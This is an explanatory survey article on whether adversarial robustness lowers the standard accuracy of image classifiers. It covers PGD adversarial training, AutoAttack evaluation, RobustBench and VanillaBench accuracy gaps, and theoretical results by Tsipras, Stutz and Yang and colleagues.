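# Whether adversarial robustness costs image classifiers standard accuracy

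## Robustness, standard accuracy and four meanings of "trade-off"

An image classifier assigns an image one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. Nearly all classifiers in use are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, set by training on labelled images. A network trained in the ordinary way labels most photographs correctly, but someone who knows its parameters can usually change a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference and the network returns a wrong label. The changed image is called an adversarial example. Other training methods produce networks that resist many such changes, but these more robust networks tend to make more mistakes on ordinary photographs. Researchers call this the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. They use the phrase for at least four different claims about what causes the extra mistakes,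 and an experiment that supports one claim may be irrelevant to the others.

Most of the evidence comes from four public collections of labelled images. MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as ship and frog. CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size in a hundred classes, with far fewer examples of each. ImageNet contains more than a million larger photographs, which most experiments sort into 1,000 classes.

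### Two accuracies and a budget

Standard accuracy, which many papers call "clean accuracy", is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them within a fixed limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attacker who stays within the budget can make it mislabel 35 of those 90. Its standard accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 55%.

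An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, and a classifier with perfect robust accuracy would also have perfect standard accuracy. The two can therefore conflict only among imperfect classifiers, where the one with the highest robust accuracy may not have the highest standard accuracy. Researchers usually measure the loss of standard accuracy by the accuracy gap, which is how far a robust network's standard accuracy falls below that of a comparable network given standard training, which uses only unaltered images. If the robust network reaches 84% and the other reaches 94%, the gap is 10 percentage points.

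Training procedures work with a loss rather than with accuracy directly. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as a network with parameters θ assigns less probability to the correct label y of image x. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the two goals as two averages over the data distribution, the (in principle endless) source from which images and labels come:

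expected loss = E [ L(θ, x, y) ]

expected worst-case loss = E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over every change δ whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε

E stands for the average. With a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the first line equals one minus the standard accuracy and the second equals one minus the robust accuracy. The Bayes-optimal classifier is the one with the lowest possible error on unaltered data, given full knowledge of the distribution. Nobody can compute it for photographs, but much of the theory is about whether it is robust.

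The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A digital colour image stores three brightness values per pixel, each from 0 to 255, and an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can change every value by up to 8 steps. A red value of 120, for example, could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If brightness is scaled to run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change one value by half the range, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by a little over 2 steps of 255 each. An attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 size of about 1.7, so the attacks possible under the two budgets are quite different, and a robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without its norm and ε.

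*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, set the budgets that most later work has followed: 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for both CIFAR datasets, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. Such budgets are meant to ensure that no permitted change alters the true label. Any claim that robustness and accuracy conflict is about a budget between two extremes. With a budget of zero, standard and robust accuracy are equal. With a budget of half the brightness range, no classifier could be robust, because an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

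### How the attack works, and how to train against it

To find the worst permitted change exactly, one would have to search every image within the budget. Attackers use the network's own gradient instead, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD (strictly an ascent, since the attacker wants a higher loss). In the L-infinity form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it begins at a random point within the budget around the original image. It then computes the gradient, moves every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has strayed too far from the original. Then it repeats:

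x(t+1) = Π ( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) )

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and Π is the projection that pulls the image back into the permitted region. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale, so the red value of 120 can reach 128 within the seven steps and stay there. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε, which works about as well only where the loss is nearly linear across the whole permitted region.

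Adversarial training builds this attack into the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state its aim as a min-max problem, to choose the parameters θ that minimise the expected worst-case loss:

min over θ of E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖ at most ε

For each batch of training images, the procedure approximates the inner maximum by running PGD on every image to attack the current network. It then works toward the outer minimum by adjusting the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. This adjustment changes the network's weak points, so the next batch needs a new attack. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

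Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, gives the reason to expect training on worst-case images to work. Under smoothness conditions, the gradient at the worst-case image gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Common networks do not meet those conditions exactly, and PGD only approximates the worst case, so the justification is partly empirical, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge.

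The objective has no separate term for unaltered images. The worst-case loss is never smaller than the ordinary loss, so reducing the worst-case loss to zero would also reduce the ordinary loss to zero. But while the worst-case loss stays well above zero, the objective allows training to misclassify some unaltered images if doing so protects others from attack.

### Why a weak attack flatters a network

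An attack that fails on an image does not prove that the image is safe. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general and NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, and a weak attack leaves that share high. Certification methods give lower bounds by proving that no permitted change to a given image can cause an error, but these bounds are often far too low.

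PGD can be a weak attack for reasons that have little to do with the network's robustness. A badly chosen step size can make it stall, and the loss can give it poor gradients. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the example of multiplying a network's raw output scores by a large constant. The predicted labels stay the same, but the probability of the top label moves so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the image counts as robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named the general phenomenon "obfuscated gradients" and showed how to attack defences that depend on it.

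A network with useless gradients can keep the standard accuracy of ordinary training and also appear robust, so it can be mistaken for proof that the trade-off has disappeared.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a remedy. It is a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings to tune. The first two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that divides the correct label's lead by the spread among the top scores, so that multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and checks the output scores, so it doesn't need gradients. Each attack runs on the images that survived the previous ones, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if it survives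 all four.

For 48 of 49 published deterministic classifiers, Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy with AutoAttack than the original papers had reported. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. They call AutoAttack a minimal test and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. RobustBench therefore excludes some designs that defeat standard attacks without being robust, such as networks that add randomness to their outputs, and invites further attacks tailored to particular defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool. The accuracy measured with AutoAttack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, usually a much tighter one than a short run of PGD gives.

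### Four claims under one name

Someone who says that robustness costs accuracy may mean any of these:

1. The data distribution allows no classifier, of any kind, that is both robust and accurate.
2. Such classifiers exist, but not among networks of the given capacity. (Capacity is how complex a function a network can represent; researchers usually approximate it by width, depth or number of parameters.)
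3. The class of networks contains one, but the training set is too small to find it.
4. The networks and the data would suffice, and present training objectives, optimisers or architectures miss the solution.

The claim about the distribution is the strongest because it covers every possible function, so no better classifier could avoid the conflict at that budget. Tsipras and colleagues prove it for an artificial distribution, where they call the conflict "an inherent trait of the data distribution itself". For photographs, one kind of evidence would be images of different classes that lie very close together. If a cat and a dog lie within 2ε of each other, an attacker can turn either one into the image halfway between them, and the classifier's label for that image will be wrong for at least one of them. That limits robust accuracy. If they lie within ε of each other, a classifier that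 is robust on the cat must label the unaltered dog a cat, so standard accuracy falls too. Another kind of evidence would be a pattern that helps predict the label on unaltered images, that an attacker can reverse within the budget, and that nothing else in the image can replace.

A single classifier with high accuracy of both kinds would refute the claim, and people are the obvious candidate. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) both set the claim aside because people are by definition robust to imperceptible changes. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks exploit fragile patterns that people ignore. The human example does seem to show that a robust classifier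 can be accurate, but it is less clear whether one can match the last few percentage points of an ordinary network's accuracy, which are often what the dispute is about. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proposes a different check, measuring how far apart images of different classes lie in real datasets. Wide separation would count against the claim, though a finite dataset may lack the rare close pairs that the full distribution contains.

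Nakkiran's own proposal is the claim about capacity. A simple boundary may separate the images, but a boundary that also stays clear of every permitted change to them must be more complex. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, start from the same distinction between a conflict within low-complexity classes of classifier and one that remains when any classifier is allowed. The natural test fixes the data, the budget and the training method and varies only the size of the network. The results would support the claim if the gap closed as networks grew, or if small networks could fit the unaltered training images but not the altered ones. They would count against it if the gap did not shrink in networks that already label almost every altered training image correctly. Raghunathan and colleagues raise a related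 objection, that deep networks are expressive enough to fit even random labels. This weakens the claim but does not refute it, because fitting a finite set of images takes less capacity than being right everywhere around images not yet seen.

Varying the amount of training data is the cleanest way to tell some of these claims apart. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that a conflict caused by the distribution, or by too restricted a class of networks, persists even with infinite data. A conflict caused by a small training set should fade as the set grows. The small-training-set explanation would be supported by an accuracy gap that shrinks steadily with more images, and by a network that is far more robust on its training images than on test images. A gap that levels off above zero, or widens, would count against it. Because real datasets are finite, the argument always involves extrapolating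 beyond the largest training set tested.

Yang and colleagues defend the claim about methods, that the trade-off results from current techniques and is not inherent. The best support would be a new objective or architecture that raised both standard and robust accuracy with the same data and a similar number of parameters, and that withstood AutoAttack and attacks designed specifically for it. A hand-built network that is robust and accurate, but that training never reaches, would also support the claim. Evidence against it is harder to find, because even many failed methods would not rule out one that works.

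There is also a stronger version of this, in which no feasible method would work. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) gives an earlier list of four explanations for adversarial vulnerability, which includes limited computation instead of the limited capacity in the list above. Under that explanation, there may be enough data to identify a robust classifier, but finding it would take impossibly long. If this were proved for realistic images, the failure would still be one of methods, but there would be no hope of finding better ones.

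Bubeck and colleagues present their four possibilities as mutually exclusive. Nakkiran, whose list is similar, warns that such hypotheses can overlap, giving the example of a training algorithm that finds only networks too simple to be robust, which is a failure of both method and complexity. His view seems more useful for explaining measured gaps. In a 10-point gap on CIFAR-10, one point could come from ambiguous images, several from the size of the training set and the rest from the training objective. Closing half of that gap by adding data would identify one cause and leave the others open.

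## How much standard accuracy published robust models give up

RobustBench lists nearly two hundred robust networks, and the quickest way to estimate how much robustness lowers standard accuracy is to compare them with ordinary networks. Such comparisons are observational, because the networks weren't built to differ only in robustness. Part of any gap in accuracy may come from differences in size, training data or how carefully the networks were trained.

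### Accurate and less accurate networks from standard training

In an early comparison, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested whether more accurate networks were easier to attack, using 18 well-known ImageNet networks that had all had standard rather than robust training. Strong attacks fooled all 18 almost every time, so robust accuracy under a large perturbation budget would hardly have separated them. Su and colleagues instead measured how large a change the attacker needed. They started from 1,000 random validation images, excluded those a network already misclassified, and searched for the smallest change that made the network return a randomly chosen wrong label.

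AlexNet, a 2012 network with 56.9% standard accuracy, needed the largest changes. NASNet, the most accurate of the 18 at 82.7%, needed much smaller ones. Su and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

smallest L-infinity change ≈ (2.9 · ln(1 − standard accuracy) + 6.2) × 10⁻²

On this curve, the change needed falls from about 0.038 at AlexNet's accuracy to about 0.011 at NASNet's, and each halving of the error rate reduces it by 0.02. The pattern also held on just the 327 images that all 18 networks labelled correctly, so it doesn't come from testing the networks on different images.

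The curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because Su and colleagues fitted it to only the six networks on the Pareto frontier. No other network in the study beat any of these six on both accuracy and robustness. The more accurate of any two networks on the frontier must therefore be less robust, so the curve had to slope downward and only its logarithmic shape is a finding. Some networks off the frontier do badly on both measures. MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network for mobile devices, has a standard accuracy of 59.1%, barely above AlexNet's, and was among the easiest to attack.

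The 18 networks also differ in depth, layer design and input size, any of which could affect robustness. Su and colleagues found that a network's architecture family affected robustness more than its number of parameters did. Within a family, where networks are more alike, the trade-off seems to disappear. Deeper ResNets were more accurate than shallower ones (75.6% with 50 layers, 77.8% with 152) and slightly more robust to L-infinity changes. Inception networks showed the same pattern.

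These differences are among networks that all fail under attack. Croce and colleagues include an ordinary ResNet-50 in their collection of models for reference, and it has a standard accuracy of 76.52% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% under AutoAttack at 4/255 in L-infinity. To find out how much standard accuracy is lost in making a network robust, one has to look at networks trained for robustness.

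### Robust networks and their ordinary counterparts

Papers on robust training usually report the new network's standard and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy the same architecture reaches with standard training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the missing figures for 186 entries on four RobustBench leaderboards. For each entry, Bunzel subtracted several reference values from the network's standard accuracy. Some come from Papers with Code, a public collection of benchmark results: the best standard accuracy on the dataset, the median, the median of the top ten, and the best result up to the year the robust network appeared. Another is the accuracy of the same architecture with standard training. Bunzel used a related architecture as a proxy when no published figure could be found.

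The table gives the mean accuracies and the mean gaps in percentage points. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack at the budget shown.

| Leaderboard | Networks | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best standard network | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only | Ten most robust: gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 networks) | −5.9 |
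| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 networks) | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 networks) | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 networks) | −13.1 |

The gap to the best standard network overstates how much accuracy robust training loses, because such networks tend to be larger or newer and trained on far more data. Bunzel tried to exclude networks that used outside data, but the best result stayed the same on every dataset. On ImageNet that result is 91.0%, from CoCa, a model trained on images paired with text, so the filter evidently missed some. Matching by year hardly changes the gap either, because the records are old. Using the median standard result instead cuts the ImageNet gap to 9.5 points, but the results included in that median go as low as 38.1%, and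 some come from networks given only a few examples per class.

Comparing a robust model with a standard model of the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of robust training, but 94 of the 184 entries that have a match are matched only to a proxy. On CIFAR-10, exact matches give similar or slightly larger gaps in standard accuracy, so using proxies makes little difference there.

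The mean loss of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 is almost certainly too large. Bunzel had no standard accuracy for WideResNet-70-16, a convolutional network 70 layers deep and 16 times the basic width, and substituted the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The CIFAR-100 comparison seems to use that network's CIFAR-10 accuracy, 95.34%. The most robust CIFAR-100 entry has a standard accuracy of 75.13%, and Bunzel lists it as 20.21 points below its match, which implies that the match has an accuracy of 95.34%. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 14.0-point loss from exact matches is a safer estimate, though it is based on ten networks.

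Bunzel reports two cases in which a robust network had higher standard accuracy than its matched architecture, by 0.40 points on the CIFAR-10 L2 leaderboard and by 0.39 on ImageNet. The ImageNet case appears to be the ordinary ResNet-50 among the 30 entries, which has zero robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy is 76.52%, 0.39 points above the 76.13% that Bunzel's other ImageNet figures imply for the reference ResNet-50. Without this entry, the mean ImageNet gap would be about 8.8 points.

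The L2 case is a real robust network, a WideResNet-70-16 with 95.74% standard accuracy and 82.32% robust accuracy. But it was trained on extra images and is compared with a smaller WideResNet-40-8 trained without them. Two other WideResNet-70-16 entries for L2 also exceed the smaller network's standard accuracy, with 95.54% and 95.51%, so Bunzel's count of exceptions is too low.

Four of the 98 entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L-infinity leaderboard are barely robust, with robust accuracy below 2%. One of these, a ResNet-18 with 90.84% standard and 1.35% robust accuracy, has the smallest exact-match gap on the leaderboard, 2.2 points. A five-layer network with 44.73% standard accuracy has the largest gap to the best standard network, 54.8 points. Its designers accepted a large loss of accuracy so that they could prove its robustness. Ensembles such as MixedNUTS, which combine a robust network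 with an accurate one that isn't robust, are among the entries that give up the least standard accuracy.

The ten most robust networks on each leaderboard are a better guide to how much standard accuracy robust models now give up. Their standard accuracy is 5.7 to 21.2 points below that of the best standard network and 4.6 to 15.1 points below that of the median standard network, but on every leaderboard it is higher than the average for all entries. Standard and robust accuracy therefore tend to rise together across published robust networks, probably because the most robust entries are also among the newest and largest and have the most training data. It would be unsafe to infer from this that robustness improves accuracy, just as it would be to infer the opposite from Su and colleagues' frontier.

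### Variation by budget, dataset and year

The L2 leaderboard has much smaller gaps than the L-infinity one for the same dataset, as expected from its weaker budget. The two averages cover different networks, so a pair of models from one team gives a cleaner comparison. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 for each budget, adding synthetic images to the training set. Croce and colleagues list the L2 version at 95.16% standard accuracy and the L-infinity version at 92.44%, which is 2.7 points lower.

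With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the same team's WideResNet-28-10 falls 3.6 percentage points short of Bunzel's standard reference on CIFAR-10 (96.0%). On CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists it at 72.58%, it falls 8.2 points short, more than twice as much. But the error rate nearly doubles on CIFAR-10, from 4.0% to 7.6%, and rises by only about two fifths on CIFAR-100, from 19.3% to 27.4%. Whether robustness reduces accuracy more on harder datasets therefore depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a relative increase in error. ImageNet is even harder to compare because its leaderboard uses half the L-infinity budget.

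In 2021 Croce and colleagues observed that every highly robust network on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity leaderboard had lost noticeable standard accuracy. The loss has since shrunk. By Bunzel's yearly averages, robust CIFAR-10 networks trailed the best standard network of the time by 14.9 points in 2020 and by 8.1 in 2024. On ImageNet the gap fell from 30.0 points to 13.7 over the same years. However, the CIFAR-10 gap was smaller in 2023 than in 2024, and some of the averages rest on very few networks. The 2018 figure for CIFAR-10 comes from a single network by Mądry and colleagues, with 87.14% standard and 44.04% robust accuracy. The top entry from 2024 has 93.68% and 73.71%, a gain over six years of 6.5 points in standard accuracy and almost 30 points in robust accuracy at the same perturbation budget.

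RobustBench has no entries from after 2024, so VanillaBench misses later work. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. After very long adversarial training with synthetic images, the largest network reached 95.76% standard and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in L-infinity, 97.00% and 86.06% in L2, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at the usual budgets.

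The robust networks are still 3.7, 2.5 and 13.6 points less accurate than the best standard networks in VanillaBench. The CIFAR-100 network is more accurate than a standard WideResNet-28-10, but that comparison, like one between AlexNet and NASNet, is between different architectures. The proper comparison would be with the same transformer after equally long standard training on the same images.

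### Unequal recipes and unequal data

Even with architecture and perturbation budget fixed, the gap depends heavily on training. Among the WideResNet-28-10 entries on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity leaderboard with more than 50% robust accuracy, standard accuracy ranges from 86.46% to 93.69%, a spread of 7.2 points that is nearly as large as the mean gap.

When the gap is small, the choice of standard network can also determine whether a robust model appears to lose or gain accuracy. For WideResNet-28-10, Bunzel uses the 96.0% accuracy from the paper that introduced the architecture, while the standard copy in RobustBench reaches 94.78%. Wang and colleagues' L2 network, at 95.16%, is about 0.8 points below the first figure and 0.4 points above the second.

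Many of the differences between published robust models are in training settings that papers treat as minor, such as weight decay, batch size and when training stops. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) compares these settings and reports that poor choices can badly reduce a robust network's performance. Some of the standard accuracy that robust models appear to give up may therefore be lost to poor tuning.

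Good tuning can also widen the gap when the goal is robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training in which a number β sets the weight on robustness, and tried several values of β. Raising β from 2 to 3 lowered standard accuracy from 95.21% to 94.35% and raised robust accuracy from 71.22% to 71.31%. That would be a poor trade for most uses, but leaderboards rank networks by robust accuracy, so a team aiming for first place has reason to accept it. At β = 6, both figures were lower than at β = 3.

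Unequal data probably makes the loss of standard accuracy look smaller than it is. RobustBench labels about a quarter of the CIFAR L-infinity entries as using extra data, but the label doesn't cover synthetic images. The top CIFAR-10 entry trained on 300 million of them and still counts as having no extra data. The standard reference networks mostly had only the ordinary training set, and might well have improved with more data. Bunzel's ImageNet references are also somewhat low, because they come from an original training recipe that has since been improved. Ranking by robust accuracy biases the comparison in the opposite direction, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Bunzel proposes evaluating both kinds of network under a single protocol and training standard versions of the architectures that have no published figure. That would give better references, but the robust networks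 would still differ in recipe and data.

### Why the gap fits all four claims

Even if a comparison with equal recipes and equal data confirmed a gap of several points on CIFAR-10, any of the four claims could explain it. Networks could fall short because the data distribution rules out a classifier that is both robust and accurate, because all the networks so far have been too small, because all the training sets have been too small, or because everyone has relied on variants of one flawed method. Most leading entries do use variants of one method, PGD adversarial training.

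The gap has narrowed over time, which means that part of the earlier loss was avoidable. The cause is hard to identify because successive models tend to differ in several ways at once. For example, on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity budget, Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 reaches 93.25% standard and 70.69% robust accuracy, against 92.44% and 67.31% for their smaller WideResNet-28-10. But the larger network was also trained on 50 million synthetic images and the smaller one on 20 million, so the improvement can't be attributed to capacity alone.

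Published networks put an upper bound on how much standard accuracy a classifier must lose to be robust. If Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures hold up under stronger attacks, a classifier with 95.76% standard accuracy and about 75% robust accuracy exists. A classifier that robust therefore needn't lose more than about 4 points of standard accuracy on this distribution, even compared with a perfect one. The bound applies only at that level of robustness. No network on the leaderboard comes near 90% robust accuracy at this perturbation budget, so the published results don't limit how much standard accuracy a classifier that robust would have to lose.

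## Proofs that the two goals conflict, and proofs that they need not

Unlike published networks, a proof can show that a better classifier is impossible, because it can cover every possible classifier. But it applies only to data distributions that meet its assumptions, and nobody can write down the distribution of photographs. Much of the dispute over these proofs is therefore about whether real images resemble the distributions in them.

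### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

The best-known proof of a conflict comes from Tsipras and colleagues. Their artificial distribution has two equally common classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, called features, which stand in for the patterns in an image:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- x₂ to x(d+1) are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

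With p = 0.95, the first feature is strong and gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other features is weak, with a sign that matches the label only 51.2% of the time when η = 0.03. But if d = 10,000, the average of these weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier that ignores the strong feature and outputs the sign of this average has a standard accuracy of about 99.9%.

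Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06, an L-infinity budget. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves the mean of their average to −0.03y, three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the averaging classifier's robust accuracy is about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has standard and robust accuracy of 95%.

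One might hope that some cleverer combination of the features would reach 99% on both. Tsipras and colleagues prove that none does. For any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, and any L-infinity budget of at least 2η,

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 96% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is 95%, and it can't be tightened there because a classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves it.

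The proof depends on the attack making the weak features of a +1 input look exactly like those of an unaltered −1 input. After the attack, no classifier can distinguish +1 inputs whose strong feature is correct from unaltered −1 inputs whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that answers "+1" is right on the attacked inputs but wrong on the unaltered ones. Because the attacked inputs make up 95% of their class and the unaltered ones only 5% of theirs, each point of standard accuracy given up here gains 19 points of robust accuracy. By the same reasoning, each point given up for attacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong gains only 1/19 of a point. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 19 times the error rate on unaltered inputs.

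This argument applies to any classifier and any amount of training data, so neither a larger network nor more data would remove the conflict. Nakkiran's similar result covers only linear classifiers. The training method doesn't cause the conflict either. Tsipras and colleagues also analyse a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to separate the classes by a wide margin, assuming slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d, or 0.04 here) and p of at most 0.975. Standard training gives it more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weight of every weak feature to zero, and both standard and robust accuracy are then p.

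To see whether anything similar happens with real images, they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold set by the size of the allowed perturbation. When they gave an ordinary classifier only the most strongly correlated pixels and then added weaker ones, its standard accuracy rose and its robust accuracy fell. The mechanism therefore also occurs in real data, though a linear classifier on two digits is much simpler than a deep network on photographs.

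### Whether the attacker changes the true label

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that the attacker in this proof changes the input's true label. They count an altered input as an adversarial example only if the classifier mislabels it and the original label is still the most probable one, given the altered input and the data distribution. In their example, every input in class +1 is the number 0 and every input in class −1 is the number ε. An attacker who can change inputs by up to ε can turn 0 into ε, and no classifier can then give both the altered input and a natural ε their original labels. But every natural input equal to ε belongs to class −1, so under their definition a classifier that labels the altered input −1 has made no mistake.

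Stutz and colleagues apply their definition to a version of the Tsipras distribution with a single weak feature. They check an input whose strong feature already points to the wrong class, so that after the attack both features do. This easy case covers only one input in twenty when p = 0.95. To test the objection on the other inputs, one can compare the strength of the evidence from the strong and weak features.

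The natural measure is the log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable one label is than the other. The features are independent given the label, so their log-odds add up. A correct strong feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, in favour of the true label. Each weak feature xᵢ contributes 2ηxᵢ in favour of +1. Together, the 10,000 weak features contribute an average of 2dη² = 18 in favour of the true label, with a standard deviation of 6. The attack changes this average to −18, which the strong feature's 2.9 is far too small to offset.

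So the objection holds for nearly all inputs. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which adds up all this evidence, labels about 99.95% of unaltered inputs correctly. After the attack, it assigns about 99.4% of inputs to the other class, which is correct by the standard of Stutz and colleagues.

This doesn't depend on the particular numbers chosen for the weak features. Their average must typically lie more than 1.64 standard deviations from zero to be more accurate than a 95% strong feature. Their log-odds then average at least 5.4, which outweighs the strong feature's 2.9. So at this value of p, whenever the weak features together are more accurate than the strong one, reversing them usually reverses the most probable label too.

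Whether this objection defeats the theorem depends on what "true label" means for a photograph. Tsipras and colleagues don't discuss the objection, but their remarks on human vision suggest a reply. They assume that people ignore the permitted changes. Suppose a photograph of a cat contains thousands of faint patterns that usually accompany cats, and an attacker reverses them all. "Frog" may now be the most probable label under the benchmark's statistics. People still see a cat, and someone who wants a classifier to agree with people will count "frog" as an error. This reply fits Tsipras and colleagues' explanation of why networks outscore people on some benchmarks.

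They can also argue that even if a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists for some benchmark, today's networks may owe part of their accuracy to fragile patterns that robust training would remove. That seems plausible, but it is a much weaker claim, because the loss of accuracy would then come from present networks and training methods rather than from the data distribution, as it does in the theorem.

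Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on their definition and could change under another, such as one based on the worst-case loss. Their definition also works only for altered inputs that the distribution could have produced. If no camera would produce an altered photograph, the distribution doesn't determine its most probable label. The reply from human vision therefore seems stronger for photographs than for the artificial distribution, which has no human observer to decide the label.

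Even if one accepts the theorem's notion of robustness, the loss of standard accuracy it implies depends on p. A classifier that uses only the strong feature loses almost 5 points because that feature is wrong 5% of the time. If the features that survive an attack determined every label, p would be 1 and a robust classifier would lose no accuracy. For photographs, the loss depends on how often the robust content of an image is not enough to determine the label but fragile patterns are, and the theorem does not estimate this.

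### When the classes lie far apart

Yang and colleagues argue that photographs do not create this conflict. The two artificial classes overlap because a normal distribution has no upper or lower limit. But if photographs of different classes never come close to each other, a classifier can keep its decision boundary away from every image.

Their condition is r-separation, which means that any two images of different classes lie at least 2r apart. Under it, they prove that some classifier has perfect robust accuracy for changes of size up to r. The classifier computes the distance from its input x to the nearest possible image of each class, and chooses the class with the smallest distance:

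g(x) = the class i for which dist(x, class i) is smallest

An unaltered image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is less than r from the cats and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it "cat". The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including L-infinity and L2.

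To find out whether the condition is realistic, Yang and colleagues measured L-infinity distances in four datasets. These were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". For each training image, and then for each test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance found, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

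| Dataset | Budget ε | Separation needed (2ε) | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of differently labelled training images is more than three times as far apart as needed for an attack budget of 0.031. If an attacker changes one of them by that much, it is still at least 0.181 from the other. SVHN has the narrowest margin, with its closest pair about one and a half times as far apart as needed.

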